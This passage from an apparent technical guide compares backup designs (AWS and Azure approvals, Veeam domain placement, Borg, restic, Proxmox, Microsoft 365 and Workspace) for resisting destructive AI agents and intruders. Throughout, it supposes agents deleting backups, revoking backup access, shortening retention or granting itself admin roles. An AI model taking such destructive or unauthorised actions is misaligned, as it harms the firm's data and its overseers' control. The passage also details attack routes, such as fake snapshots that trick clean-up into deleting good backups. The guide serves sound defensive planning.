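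Approval by habit is harder to prevent. Salomon and colleagues describe developers who switched off their agents' approval prompts altogether. The comparison is imperfect because coding agents ask for approval far more often than backup administrators do, but a security administrator who receives requests every few days could easily stop reading them. This might happen if an agent keeps proposing shorter retention to save on storage. The company could collect such changes into one monthly review, so that a request at any other time looks unusual. This would be better than excluding policy changes from the guard, which would let the agent shorten retention without asking.

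### Waiting for approval during a recovery

Approvals slow legitimate work too. AWS says that multi-party approval may be a poor choice for operations that must happen immediately. Approval requests expire after 24 hours, and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* says that an approver's silence counts as a rejection. If a company requested approval after a Friday-afternoon deletion like the one at PocketOS, and too few team members checked their mail, its first request would expire on Saturday.

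In AWS, staff who still control the account that owns the vault can restore from it without asking the team, so the delay affects them only if they lose that account. The alternative then is to regain access through AWS support.

Azure doesn't require approval for restores by default, but a company can turn the requirement on. Microsoft recommends treating restores as critical operations because they can expose sensitive data. A hospital might reasonably accept the approval delay to protect patient records. A small firm that mainly fears losing its database should probably not require approval for restores, since a thief with production access can usually copy the live data anyway.

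Approval teams can also stop working without anyone noticing, as people leave or change jobs. AWS classes an approver as inactive if they fail to respond in two or more sessions, or if their login has been disabled or deleted. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes a test request, introduced in March, that checks whether approvers are reachable. This test measures only whether people respond, so a company should also run its own drill with a request that approvers ought to reject, such as one that names the wrong vault, and see how many approve it.

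## Veeam servers in the production Windows domain

Azure's Resource Guard and AWS's approval teams protect vaults that a cloud provider runs. Companies that back up on-premises servers usually run and administer the backup server themselves. Veeam Backup & Replication is one of the most widely used products for these backups. Its central server schedules backups, stores the passwords it needs to reach production systems, and can delete old backups. Many companies join that server to the same Active Directory domain as the machines it backs up.

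### What joining the domain changes

A Windows machine outside any domain keeps its own list of users and passwords. Once a company joins it to a domain, the machine also accepts the domain's users, and Windows automatically makes the domain's administrators local administrators of the machine. In version 12, Veeam by default gives every local administrator its Backup Administrator role. A domain administrator can therefore open Veeam and delete backups, even if nobody meant to give that person access to them.

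Removing domain administrators from the backup server's local Administrators group does not keep them out, because they can add themselves back through group policy, which applies settings to many machines in the domain. They can also use it to install software or run scripts on the backup server. Anyone who can reset a backup administrator's domain password can also sign in as that person.

Veeam can require a second administrator to approve deletions. On a domain-joined server, a domain administrator could reset the second administrator's password and approve the request, or bypass Veeam and delete the backup files from the server's disk. An agent might delete the files without malicious intent if someone asked it to free up space on the company's Windows servers and it found one full of large, old files.

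Firms join the Veeam server to the production domain mainly because it is convenient. Staff need only one login, people who leave lose access automatically, and the server gets the same updates and security settings as every other machine. Some firms join every new Windows server without considering what it does. Veeam advises against joining its server to the production domain, but the security company Rapid7 (2025) believes this is relatively common.

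### Nine flaws open to any domain user

An agent with domain administrator rights can delete these backups without exploiting a software flaw. But between March 2025 and June 2026, Veeam fixed at least nine flaws that could have been exploited by any domain user, including a temporary worker or an agent running under an ordinary employee's login. Eight of them let the user run programs on the backup server or a machine supporting it. The other, CVE-2026-21668, let the user tamper with files in a repository, where Veeam stores backups.

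| Date of advisory | Flaw | Version | Severity out of 10 | Limited to domain-joined machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | CVE-2025-23120 | 12 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 17 June 2025 | CVE-2025-23121 | 12 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 14 October 2025 | CVE-2025-48983 and CVE-2025-48984 | 12 | 9.9 each | Yes |
| 12 March 2026 | CVE-2026-21666 and CVE-2026-21667 | 12 | 9.9 each | Not stated |
| 12 March 2026 | CVE-2026-21668 | 12 | 8.8 | Not stated |
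| 12 March 2026 | CVE-2026-21669 | 13 on Windows | 9.9 | Not stated |
| 9 June 2026 | CVE-2026-44963 | 12 | 9.4, on a newer scale | Yes |

Veeam's *CVE-2025-23120* (2025) advised installing the update and consulting the company's guide on whether to put a backup server in a domain. Researchers soon said publicly that they could bypass the fix, according to Rapid7's *Critical Veeam Backup & Replication CVE-2025-23121*. In June, Veeam (2025) fixed a second flaw, which CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in Veeam Backup & Replication* (2025) describes as probably a bypass of the first fix.

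In October, Veeam (2025) fixed two more flaws and said that its new Linux appliance and the upcoming Windows edition of version 13 were "architecturally not impacted" by flaws of this type. Five months later, Veeam (2026) fixed a flaw that domain users could exploit in that Windows edition, though not in the appliance. It may have been a different type of flaw, but customers who had upgraded to avoid the problem still had to install another urgent update. On the same day, Veeam (2026) fixed three flaws in version 12. The flaw that Veeam (2026) fixed in June did not affect version 13.

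The advisories came three to five months apart, and each one for version 12 covered all earlier builds of that version. A company that installed every update on release day would therefore still have had an exposed server throughout those 15 months. Removing the server from the domain in March 2025 would have protected it against at least five of the nine flaws, including four that Veeam had not yet announced.

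There is little evidence that anyone has exploited these flaws. The Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) had received no reports of exploitation the day after the March 2026 advisories, according to its *Veeam Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026). But NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to England's health service, warns that ransomware groups often exploit flaws in backup software soon after disclosure. In August, Tenable updated *Veeam Backup & Replication < 12.3.2.4854 (kb4869)* (2026) to show that exploits were available for the June flaw.

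Other flaws required only a low-privilege role in Veeam. A company might reasonably give a reporting agent the Backup Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only. CVE-2026-21708, which Veeam rated 9.9 and fixed in March 2026, let a Backup Viewer run code on the backup server, including the Linux appliance. In October, CESNET's *Veeam Backup & Replication opravuje 3 zraniteľnosti* reported a similar flaw in version 12, with a severity of 9.4. A less severe flaw in the same release let a Backup Viewer change or delete a master key in Enterprise Manager, Veeam's central console. Companies may need that key to decrypt backups if they lose the password. According to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Veeam* (2026), Veeam also fixed flaws in version 13 in late October, including some that allowed remote code execution.

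### How an intruder deleted Nevada's backups

In August 2025, an intruder deleted the State of Nevada's backups using administrators' credentials. The state published an unusually detailed after-action report that November, with this timeline:

- On 14 May, a state employee searching for a system administration tool downloaded a fake version containing a hidden backdoor.
- On 26 June, security software quarantined the tool, but the backdoor kept working.
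- In early and mid-August, the intruder installed remote-access software and moved between servers. On one of them, a password vault, the intruder obtained the credentials of 26 accounts.
- On 24 August, the intruder signed in to the backup server and deleted all the backup volumes. The intruder then signed in as root to the server that managed the state's virtual machines, weakened its security settings and launched ransomware on the machines that hosted them.
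- About 20 minutes later, at roughly 1:50 a.m. local time, state staff noticed the outage.

More than 60 state agencies were affected. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management describes the state's technology as federated, meaning agencies run their own systems but also rely on shared platforms. Separate agencies could therefore lose service at the same time.

Nevada restored statewide services in 28 days without paying a ransom and recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025). The state said it did not need the other 10% to restore essential services. It spent about $1.3 million on outside help, including payments to Dell for data recovery and project management, and 50 employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime. It is unclear how much of the recovered data came from the deleted backup volumes.

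It is also unclear whether the backup server ran Veeam or belonged to the state's Windows domain. A standalone server would not have helped if its password was in the same vault as the others. The intruder had been inside for more than three months by then, so an alert on the first unusual use of the vault could have given staff several days to protect the backups.

### How often attackers reach backups

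Most figures on attacks against backups come from companies that sell protection against them. Sophos, which sells security software, published a survey in 2024 of 2,974 organizations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of these, 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so attackers compromised backups in a little over half of all the attacks. Organizations with compromised backups had a median recovery cost of $3 million, compared with $375,000 for the rest.

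Veeam's 2025 survey covered 1,300 organizations, about 900 of which had suffered an attack in the previous year. It found that attackers had targeted the backup repositories of 89% of the victims and, on average, had changed or deleted 34% of the repositories. Both companies benefit from alarming figures and relied on what respondents remembered or were willing to admit. But attacks on backups would be rare only if the figures were greatly exaggerated.

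These surveys cover attacks by criminals who deliberately look for backups. They are poor evidence of how often an agent might delete backups by mistake, which probably depends more on what the agent's credentials allow.

### A standalone server

Veeam recommends putting the backup server in a workgroup or a separate management domain, according to Expert Insights' *Veeam Discloses Critical Backup & Recovery Suite Vulnerabilities*. A workgroup is the simpler option because the server belongs to no domain and keeps its own accounts. An agent with domain administrator rights then cannot sign in with a production account, reset the server's passwords or change its settings through group policy.

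However, the agent may still be able to delete the server through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines on a physical host. Many backup servers are virtual machines on the same hypervisor as production. If the hypervisor's management console accepts domain logins, the agent can delete the backup server's virtual disks without signing in to the server. In July 2024, Microsoft reported that ransomware groups were exploiting a default setting in VMware's ESXi hypervisor. An ESXi host joined to a domain gave full control to members of any domain group with a particular name, and a domain administrator could create that group. The agent can't delete a physical backup server this way.

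An agent could also reach the backups through the storage array, a cabinet of disks that several servers share. If the array's management console accepts domain logins, the agent could delete the volume that holds the backups, along with any snapshots of it. Many physical servers also have a remote-management port that lets an administrator reinstall the machine from a distance, which creates a similar risk if it accepts domain logins. Companies should therefore use local accounts for the array and the port, with passwords that nobody uses elsewhere.

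Saved passwords are probably the easiest route to overlook. A backup administrator may connect to the standalone server from an office computer that belongs to the production domain. An agent with domain administrator rights controls that computer too, so it may find the server's password in a browser, a saved remote-desktop connection or a shared password vault. The administrator should connect from a separate computer outside the domain and keep the password out of the company's main vault.

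Veeam also stores passwords for production systems, because it needs them to sign in and make backups. Someone who takes over the backup server may therefore gain access to production. The March 2026 updates fixed a flaw that let a user with few rights extract saved SSH credentials, which administrators use to control Linux machines. In August, Veeam (2026) fixed another flaw that wrote production machines' passwords in readable form to logs on those machines. The update did not remove the old logs, so Veeam advised customers to change the passwords. An agent could not use these passwords to delete backups unless one of them was also used on the backup server, which is common enough to be worth checking.

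A domain administrator can also stop new backups by disabling the domain account that Veeam uses to reach production. Existing backups survive, and Veeam reports the failed jobs. If those reports go only to a production mailbox, an agent that controls the mail system could delete them or filter them out before anyone reads them.

### A separate management domain

Local accounts are hard to manage across dozens of backup machines, because someone has to change passwords and remove the accounts of people who leave by hand on each one. A management domain solves this by giving the backup machines their own Active Directory. It has to be in a separate forest, the top-level container for Active Directory domains, because a forest's administrators can take control of every domain in it. It should also have no trust relationship with production.

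The backup server is still domain-joined, so the five flaws that affect only domain-joined machines apply to it. But only users of the management domain could exploit them, perhaps five administrators instead of 5,000 employees. An agent with administrator rights in the production domain would have no account in the management domain.

A company can undo this separation without creating a trust. Domain controllers, the servers that hold a domain's users and passwords, are often virtual machines. If the management domain's controllers run on the production hypervisor, an agent with control of that hypervisor could copy their disks and extract the password data. It could also delete the controllers, and staff would have trouble signing in to the backup server to restore anything. Copying the management domain's users into production's cloud directory would also connect the two, as it did for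 Storm-0501's victim.

The extra domain is probably not worth the effort for a firm with one or two backup servers. It needs at least two domain controllers, regular updates and someone who understands it. A neglected domain could easily be less secure than a standalone server.

### An appliance with a security officer

Version 13 of Veeam introduced the Software Appliance, a ready-made Linux system that replaces the Windows server. A host administrator manages the machine, and a security officer approves sensitive changes to it, such as enabling remote command-line access. A company can skip creating the security officer account during setup, but Veeam recommends against it.

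If the appliance uses only local accounts, an agent with domain administrator rights cannot sign in, apply group policy or approve a request as the security officer. The domain-user flaw in version 13 on Windows did not affect the appliance. But version 13 can accept sign-ins from an outside identity provider. If a company connects it to the production identity provider and gives a production group the Backup Administrator role, the agent could add itself to that group and delete backups through the ordinary console. The security officer would not necessarily see this, because the security officer's role mainly controls changes to the machine.

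Veeam's fixes show that the division of roles was imperfect. In May 2026, Veeam (2026) fixed a flaw with a severity of 8.6 that let a Backup Administrator write files anywhere on the appliance. Another flaw, fixed in March, let a Backup Administrator run code on appliances in high-availability pairs. An agent with only domain rights could not have used either flaw, but a compromised backup administrator could have used them to try to bypass the security officer.

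If the appliance runs as a virtual machine on the production hypervisor, an agent that controls the hypervisor can delete it as easily as a Windows server, without the security officer's approval. A small firm with one spare physical machine would probably gain more by using it for the backups than by choosing the appliance over Windows.

### Where these designs fall in the Essential Eight

The Essential Eight is a set of security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency. One of the measures is regular backups, and the agency defines three maturity levels for it. All three require organizations to test that they can restore their data. In the version the agency published in November 2023, the levels differ in who may read, change or delete backups:

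- At level one, ordinary accounts cannot read other users' backups, and cannot change or delete any backups.
- Level two applies the same limits to privileged accounts, except those of backup administrators.
- Level three stops everyone except backup administrators from reading even their own backups. It also stops backup administrators from changing or deleting backups during the retention period.

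A company with a domain-joined server could meet level two on paper by calling all its domain administrators backup administrators. This would defeat the purpose of the level, so only people whose job is to run the backups count as backup administrators in the table.

| Design | Highest level it can reach | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Server in the production domain | One | A flaw that lets ordinary users control the server |
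| Standalone server | Two | Domain logins on the hypervisor or storage array; a saved password |
| Server in a separate management domain | Two | The same, plus a trust or domain controllers on production's hypervisor |
| Appliance with local accounts | Two | The same as for a standalone server |
| Any of the three separate designs, with backups locked for their full retention period | Three | An administrator who can delete the locked storage from below |

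Veeam can lock backups on a hardened repository, a Linux machine that blocks their deletion until a set date. The lock has to last as long as the retention period to meet level three. A company that keeps backups for 90 days but locks them for only seven would meet level three only during each backup's first week.

A domain-joined server with a hardened repository would stay at level one because domain administrators could still read the backups. But if the repository is a physical machine with its own local accounts, those backups would be more likely to survive a destructive agent than backups on ordinary disks behind a standalone server. None of the levels limits who can stop new backups, so a company at level three still needs an alert for missing backups.

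## Borg, restic and Proxmox: pushed and pulled backups

A Veeam server makes pull backups: it signs in to production systems to collect their data, so it stores their passwords. In a push backup, the production machine signs in to the backup store and sends its data, so it holds the store's credential. The direction matters because whoever takes over a machine also gets the credentials on it.

BorgBackup (usually called Borg) and restic are open-source command-line programs that copy files into a repository, store identical pieces of data only once, and can encrypt everything before it leaves the machine. Proxmox Backup Server, also open source, mainly backs up virtual machines running on Proxmox's own virtualization platform.

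Suppose the small firm moves its customer database from RDS to its own Linux server, where a coding agent has root access, which gives it unlimited rights. Each night a backup goes to a second machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins.

### Push with full rights

In the usual Borg setup, the database server holds an SSH key for the backup server and the passphrase for the repository. The nightly job has to use both without anyone typing them, so the agent can read them too. BorgBackup's *faq.rst* warns that someone who takes over the production machine in a simple push setup can delete all its backups. An agent might do this to free space after a full backup disk caused the nightly job to fail.

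The agent could also destroy the encryption key. Borg can keep the key in a file on the production machine, and if that is the only copy, wiping the machine makes every backup unreadable. The Borg project tells users to keep an independent copy of the key even if they store it in the repository instead. The firm also needs a copy of the passphrase somewhere other than the database server.

An intruder on the backup server gains much less. They can delete every backup there, but the data is encrypted. The server also holds no credential to production, so the firm's database would keep running.

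### Push with append-only rights

An append-only credential can add backups but cannot permanently remove existing ones. Borg and restic enforce this differently.

The restic project's REST server is a small program that receives backups over the network. In append-only mode, it blocks the deletion and modification of existing backups, according to restic's *rest server*. The project added this mode in September 2017, and newer versions show at startup whether it is on, which is useful to an auditor. But the protection only works if the client must go through the server and cannot access the data directory directly, as a reply in *Creating effective append only backup* points out. If the database server also mounts the backup disk as a network folder, the agent can delete the files there.

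When someone deletes a backup in append-only mode, Borg 1, the current stable series, adds a record of the deletion to the end of the repository and leaves the earlier data in place, according to BorgBackup's *Additional Notes*. The deleted backup no longer appears in listings, but the owner can undo the deletion using a log that gives the time of each change. In the manual's example, an intruder gets in at 15:54:00, and the owner returns the repository to its state after the last earlier change, at 15:53:52.

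This works only until someone compacts the repository to free disk space. Since version 1.2, Borg has compacted only when someone runs the compact command, although an older client can still trigger compaction automatically. BorgBackup also warns that any write with full rights can make earlier deletions permanent. Compaction doesn't need the encryption key, so a firm can easily schedule it on the backup server. If it runs every Sunday, the firm has at most a week to notice a deletion.

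The agent could also remove a few pieces of a backup and leave the backup in the list. The owner should therefore have Borg verify the data before each compaction, and should also check that the files look right.

Append-only access doesn't stop the agent from reading old backups. BorgBackup's *Important notes* lists this as a March 2026 clarification to the manual. Old backups may contain customer records or passwords that staff have since removed from production.

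Borg 2 replaces append-only mode with four permission settings. According to BorgBackup's *borg serve*, "no-delete" allows reading and writing but refuses deletions outright, much as restic's server does. "Write-only" also prevents the client from reading existing backups. The other two are "read-only" and "all", the default. A firm that moves from Borg 1 must therefore choose a restriction again, or its production server will have full rights.

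Borg 2 isn't ready for this use yet. BorgBackup (2026) told users not to run its March test version on production repositories, and BorgBackup's *Borg 2.0 (preliminary information)* lists test releases but no final one.

In either program, an agent with append-only access can still remove the nightly job, send useless backups or fill the disk. Borg 1 can limit how much space a repository uses, which protects other machines that share the disk, but backups to that repository stop once it reaches the limit. Append-only rules don't restrict an intruder on the backup server, because the server is what enforces them.

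### Clean-up that an untrusted writer can mislead

Append-only repositories keep growing, so someone with full rights eventually has to remove old backups. Most firms automate this with a rule such as "keep one backup a week for three weeks". restic's *Removing backup snapshots* warns about combining such rules with append-only access, because a client without delete rights can still influence what the clean-up deletes.

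restic calls each backup a snapshot and lets the client set its date. A user in *Append-only mode* describes what follows from this. An attacker adds an empty snapshot to each of the last three weeks, dated slightly later than the real one. The clean-up keeps the latest snapshot in each week, so it keeps the three empty ones and deletes the real ones. The administrator's own credential makes the deletion, and the log shows a routine job.

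As with the flooding attack that the NCSC describes, the recommended protection is to keep every snapshot from a set period, such as the last 30 days, however many there are. restic does this with its "keep-within" option. Similarly named options keep only one snapshot per day, week or month within a period, and false snapshots can also cause those to delete real ones.

rustic's *Security considerations in append-only mode*, the manual of a separate program that uses restic's format, gives the same advice and explains its limit. If the rule keeps seven days and the clean-up runs eight days after the last good snapshot, an attacker can still get all the good ones deleted.

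An agent could cause the same loss by accident. Suppose the last good backup is from 1 March, and on 2 March an agent moves the database to a new folder without updating the backup job. The job runs every night and reports success, but it copies an empty folder. If the rule keeps seven daily snapshots, the clean-up deletes the last good one on 8 March. With a 30-day rule, that snapshot lasts until about the end of March.

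A complete stop in backups is less dangerous with restic. It counts the retention period back from the newest snapshot, ignoring any with future dates, so old snapshots don't expire if no new ones arrive. In many other systems, including RDS, they would.

A post in *Security suggestion for append-only servers* suggested that the server reject any snapshot dated more than an hour in the past. This would stop an attacker from backdating snapshots, but not from creating empty backups with correct dates for a month.

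Another part of restic's manual, quoted in *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?*, is stricter and advises against ever automating clean-up for an append-only repository that a compromised machine could write to. Waldmann (2018), who maintains Borg, reached a similar conclusion about it in *questions about append-only mode repository*. The owner can either never delete anything or, before deleting, make sure that the remaining backups are all they need. Borg offers little for that check beyond tools for listing and inspecting backups.

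Removing old snapshots from a restic repository also requires its password. *Rest-server --append-only* describes an administrator whose server stored backups for other departments. He could not remove their old snapshots because the departments kept their passwords secret. Giving him the passwords would let him read their data, while cleaning up from the departments' production machines would require giving those machines the right to delete. A separate, well-protected machine in each department would avoid both problems, but that is a lot to ask of a small team.

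A sensible compromise for the small firm is to restore the newest backup once a month, check that the customer table has roughly the expected number of rows, and then run the clean-up by hand with a 90-day rule. The extra storage should cost little because Borg and restic store unchanged data only once.

### Pull

Borg has no built-in pull mode, but BorgBackup's *Backing up in pull mode* describes several workarounds. In one, the backup server mounts the database server's disk over SSH and runs Borg itself. The database server holds neither a key to the backup server nor the repository's passphrase, so the agent has no credential for deleting backups. It can still change the files Borg will copy that night, or stop new backups by removing the backup server's login.

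However, the recipe has the backup server run programs from the mounted disk to record the names of file owners correctly. If the agent had replaced one of those programs, its version would run on the backup server. BorgBackup says to use this step only with a fully trusted client, and suggests recording owners by number instead, which makes the step unnecessary.

In other workarounds, the backup server opens the connection, but Borg still runs on the database server and sends its commands back to the repository. While the connection is open, the agent can do anything those commands are allowed to do, including deleting backups. One version also lets root on the database server use any login key that the backup server has loaded for the session. These setups need append-only rules, as push backups do. An auditor should therefore check which machine runs Borg and with what rights, as well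 as which machine opens the connection.

With this kind of pull, an intruder on the backup server gains far more than with a push. The server needs root access to production to read the whole disk, and BorgBackup's documentation warns that it "could cause unlimited damage to the client". The intruder can also read the backups, because the backup server encrypts them. If the firm lets an agent repair failed jobs on that server, the agent can access both the live database and every copy.

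### Push, then pull from the first store

In the fourth design, the database server pushes backups to one store with append-only rights, and a second store signs in to the first and copies them. The second store needs only read access to the first. Neither the database server nor the first store holds a credential to the second, so an agent that gained control of both could not delete the second store's copies.

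Keeping the second store as an exact mirror can undo this, because each sync repeats any deletions made in the first. BorgBackup warns that a fault in the original repository will also appear in a synchronized copy, and recommends that the client make separate backups to two repositories. Separate backups protect better against corruption, but they put the credentials for both repositories on the database server. If a mirror is used, the second store should keep its own dated disk snapshots so that it can return to the state before a deletion.

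The table applies when the agent has root only on the database server and the backup server runs Borg for the pull without using programs from the mounted disk.

| Design | What the agent can delete | What else it can alter or stop | What an intruder on the backup server gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push with full rights | Every backup | Retention, the contents of new backups, and the nightly job | Power to delete the backups; no access to production |
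| Push with append-only rights | Nothing permanently, unless a later clean-up or compaction completes the deletion | The contents of new backups, and the nightly job | The same |
| Pull with root access | Nothing | The contents of new backups, and the backup server's login | Full control of production and the backups |
| Push, then pull by a second store | At most the backups in the first store | The contents of new backups in both stores, and the nightly job | On the first store, power to delete its backups and spoil later copies; on the second, power to delete its copies and read the first store |

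All four designs still need an alert for missing or unusually small backups, running on a machine the agent doesn't control.

### Permissions in Proxmox Backup Server

Proxmox Backup Server separates writing, deleting and administering into different roles. An administrator can give each user or API token a role on all or part of a backup store, which Proxmox calls a datastore.

| Role | Add backups | Restore backups | Delete backups | Change the datastore's settings |
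|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatastoreBackup | Yes | Its own | No | No |
| DatastorePowerUser | Yes | Its own | Its own | No |
| DatastoreAdmin | Yes | All | All | Yes |

A production machine should have the DatastoreBackup role. The backup server can then prune on its own schedule, deleting backups that its retention rules no longer cover. Proxmox's virtualization platform can also do the pruning, which lets staff manage everything from one screen, but its token then needs the DatastorePowerUser role. An agent that found that token could delete all the backups made with it.

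Proxmox's retention rules keep a set number of backups, such as the last seven or one for each of the past four weeks. An agent with DatastoreBackup could therefore cause good backups to be deleted by making several bad ones, as in restic. Keeping weekly and monthly backups as well as the most recent ones gives staff longer to notice the bad ones.

In the March 2022 mailing-list thread *Security Proxmox Backup Server*, a user asked whether someone who hacked his production cluster could also damage the backups. Dietmar Maurer, a Proxmox developer, recommended restricting the cluster's access with the backup server's own permissions. Another reply suggested using an account that can make backups but cannot read or delete them, and granting it read access only for a restore. The standard DatastoreBackup role allows slightly more, because an account with that role can restore its own backups.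 The same reply recommended a separate encryption key for each cluster, so that one cluster could not decrypt another's data.

An agent inside a virtual machine has less control over backups than one on the host, because the host backs up the machine from outside and the machine doesn't need a backup credential. Containers, which share the host's operating system, are a partial exception because a file inside one can exclude certain data from the backup. An agent asked to make the nightly backup faster might create such a file and leave out something important.

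Proxmox can also synchronize two backup servers. In a pull job, the second server holds a credential to the first and fetches its backups, as in the fourth design. Version 3.3, released in November 2024, added push jobs, in which the first server holds a credential to the second. Push is useful if a firewall prevents the second server from connecting to the first, but it gives an intruder on the first server a way to reach the second. If a firm has to use push jobs, the credential should have only the DatastoreBackup role on the second server.

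Both kinds of job have an option to remove backups that no longer exist on the source. Proxmox leaves it off by default, and it should stay off here, because otherwise a backup deleted on the first server is also deleted on the second. The second server can prune on its own schedule instead.

### Where cloud backup services fit

Cloud backup services usually pull backups. In AWS Backup, the customer creates a role that the service uses to read production data and create recovery points. The database server doesn't need a credential for the vault, so an agent with root on that server cannot delete anything in the vault unless the server also has an AWS role with that permission.

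Auditing a service role means checking both its permissions, which determine what anyone using the role can do, and its trust policy, which determines who can use it. The trust policy for AWS Backup's role normally lists only the service. But an administrator of the production account can add another user or role to that policy, so an agent with those rights could act as the backup service.

That agent would probably gain little, since it already has administrator rights in production. The role matters more if the agent has narrower rights but can still change trust policies. AWS's default role for the service can back up and restore data, and can delete snapshots the service created, because it needs to remove expired ones. An agent that only manages access could therefore use the role to delete some backups or read data it shouldn't see. A vault lock would still protect the recovery points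 it covers.

Separate roles for backup and restore reduce this risk. The backup role runs every night and doesn't need permission to create or change databases. The restore role does, but staff use it only occasionally and can keep it disabled the rest of the time.

Some outside companies also sell backup services for AWS. They typically ask the customer to create a role that trusts the company's AWS account. The customer's administrators cannot delete copies that the company holds unless the company's console accepts their logins. However, an intruder at the company could reach many customers' production systems at once.

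### Does pull put too much access in one place?

The main objection to pull is that it gives one backup server access to every machine it backs up, whether a vendor or the firm itself runs the backup system. Suppose a firm has 40 servers. If each one pushes with its own credential, an agent that takes over one server can damage only that server's backups. But if one backup server pulls from all 40 as root, an agent that takes it over can destroy all 40 servers and their backups. The BorgBackup project makes the same point in reply to the common belief that pull is much safer than push.

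Defenders of pull answer that the backup server doesn't need root on the clients. BorgBackup describes a setup with a separate SSH key for each client and a client account that can only read the files it backs up. *borg pull wrappers*, a tool published by horazont, goes further. It uses an unprivileged account and permits backups only of the exact folders on a list, without automatically including their subfolders.

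Most of the protection in this setup comes from the read-only accounts. An intruder on the backup server could still copy data from all 40 servers, but could not use those accounts to delete it. Separate keys help less than they seem to, because the same intruder would get all 40. They are mainly useful when a single key leaks, since it opens only one server and staff can replace it without interrupting the other backups.

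Permission to read a server's whole disk can also let an intruder make changes elsewhere, because the disk usually contains private login keys, database passwords and cloud credentials. For the small firm, the safer method is to have the database server write an encrypted export to one folder each night and let the backup server read only that folder. The decryption key should be on neither machine. An agent on the backup server could then delete the exports stored there, but it could not read them or change production.

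The objection is therefore strong against pulling as root and fairly weak against pulling from a single folder. Pulling from a folder takes more work, because someone has to prepare an export for each application, and anything they leave out won't be backed up. A firm with 40 varied servers may find it easier to maintain append-only push, with a second store that pulls from the first. No backup machine then needs a login to production.

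## Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace backups

The small firm can run Borg on its own database server, but it probably keeps its email and documents in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, on servers it cannot log in to. Both suites have some built-in recovery. According to Google Cloud's *Google Workspace Backup with Afi.ai*, a Workspace administrator can restore permanently deleted data for 25 days, and Google removes a user's retained data 20 days after someone deletes the account. An agent told to clear out former employees' accounts could therefore destroy years of files before anyone asked for them. To keep data longer, firms use the provider's own backup tool or pay an outside service to make pull backups over the internet.

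### How an outside service gets access

In Microsoft 365, the backup service is an application in the firm's Entra ID tenant. An administrator reviews the permissions it requests and approves them for the whole organization, a step called tenant-wide admin consent. If the service receives application permissions, it runs in the background without a signed-in user. Administrators can also give consent with a script, and Microsoft warns that permissions granted this way take effect immediately, without review or confirmation. An agent setting up a backup service could therefore grant it far more access than it needs without anyone seeing a prompt.

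The equivalent in Google Workspace is domain-wide delegation. A super administrator, the highest Workspace role, enters the service's ID and a list of scopes, which are the kinds of data it may use. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* explains that the service can then act on behalf of users without their consent. Scopes do not limit which users it can impersonate, according to Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices*, so a service with access to Drive can open any user's files, including the finance director's.

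Backup vendors often ask for broad permissions. Veeam's *Microsoft Entra Application Permissions* lists full control of all SharePoint sites as the permission for reading them. Afi, which backs up both suites, asks Workspace customers for permission to see, edit, create and delete all their Drive files. A backup service needs some write access to restore lost data, but anyone who obtains its credential gets the same access to the live data.

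### Three powers of a production administrator

An agent with the top administrator role in either suite can revoke the backup service's access. In Workspace this takes one deletion in the admin console, and the service stops working immediately. The vendor still has the earlier copies, so the main danger is that nobody notices that backups have stopped. An agent could easily revoke access by mistake, because Google advises administrators to delete the access of applications they no longer need, and a backup service that no employee ever opens can look unneeded.

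The agent may also be able to sign in to the vendor's console. Many firms connect that console to production's single sign-on so that staff need no extra password. Some vendors give production administrators access automatically. Nexetic's *Role-based access control (RBAC)* describes a backup portal in which every Global Administrator of the customer's Microsoft tenant keeps full rights, even after the customer sets up narrower roles for other people. If full rights in a console include deletion, an agent that controls one of these administrator accounts could delete the backups as well as the production data.

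Ending the subscription does harm more slowly. According to NetApp's *Data deletion*, customers of its Microsoft 365 backup service keep normal access for 30 days after a paid subscription expires, lose access for the next 30, and have all their data deleted from day 61. Nobody has to request the deletion, so an agent that cancels software the company doesn't seem to use could set this process off, as could an expired payment card.

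### Microsoft 365 Backup

Microsoft sells its own backup tool for Exchange mailboxes, OneDrive accounts and SharePoint sites. The copies never leave Microsoft 365. They are kept in append-only storage, so ransomware that rewrites a file cannot change the earlier versions. But Microsoft says deletion "isn't blocked" because customers may want to leave the service or privacy law may oblige them to erase someone's data.

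Global Administrators and holders of a dedicated Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator role control the whole tool. An agent with either role could interfere with the backups in several ways:

- It could remove a mailbox or site from its backup policy. New backups stop, but Microsoft keeps each existing one for a year from its creation. The same happens to a user's backups if someone deletes the user from Entra ID.
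- It could delete the backups of a single mailbox or site, which Microsoft calls offboarding. Administrators have been able to do this by script since September 2025. They must first remove the item from its policy, and Microsoft lets them cancel the deletion for 90 days.
- It could switch off the whole tool in the billing settings, which starts the deletion of every backup.
- It could shorten the recovery window. This was fixed at one year until July, when Microsoft (2026) let administrators choose anything from three months to two years for each policy. Shortening it permanently deletes the older backups after a grace period. An agent asked to reduce costs might propose exactly this.

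Billing problems can also lead to the deletion of backups, and causing one may not require any role in Microsoft 365. The tool charges an Azure subscription, and if the billing account becomes what Microsoft calls unhealthy, offboarding begins as though the customer had requested it. An agent that closes apparently unused Azure subscriptions could start the deletion of the company's mail backups. The customer can reverse this without loss by fixing the billing problem or contacting support during the grace period.

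Microsoft's documents mostly describe a fixed 90-day period for recovering deleted backups. But *Introducing Protection Unit Offboarding in Microsoft 365 Backup*, a post by a Microsoft product manager (diksha050, 2025), gives the period as "typically 30–90 days". A firm should plan for 30 days until it has tested a deletion on a mailbox it doesn't need.

Multi-admin notifications send email alerts about events such as disabling the backup tool, deleting backups and pausing a policy, but they don't require a second administrator's approval. Microsoft (2025) introduced the feature in August 2025, and customers have to turn it on. According to Microsoft, the alerts arrive in a daily digest, so they may come many hours after the event. That is soon enough for a 90-day window if someone reads them. The recipients can include a distribution list, and the firm should put at least one address outside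 the production tenant on that list.

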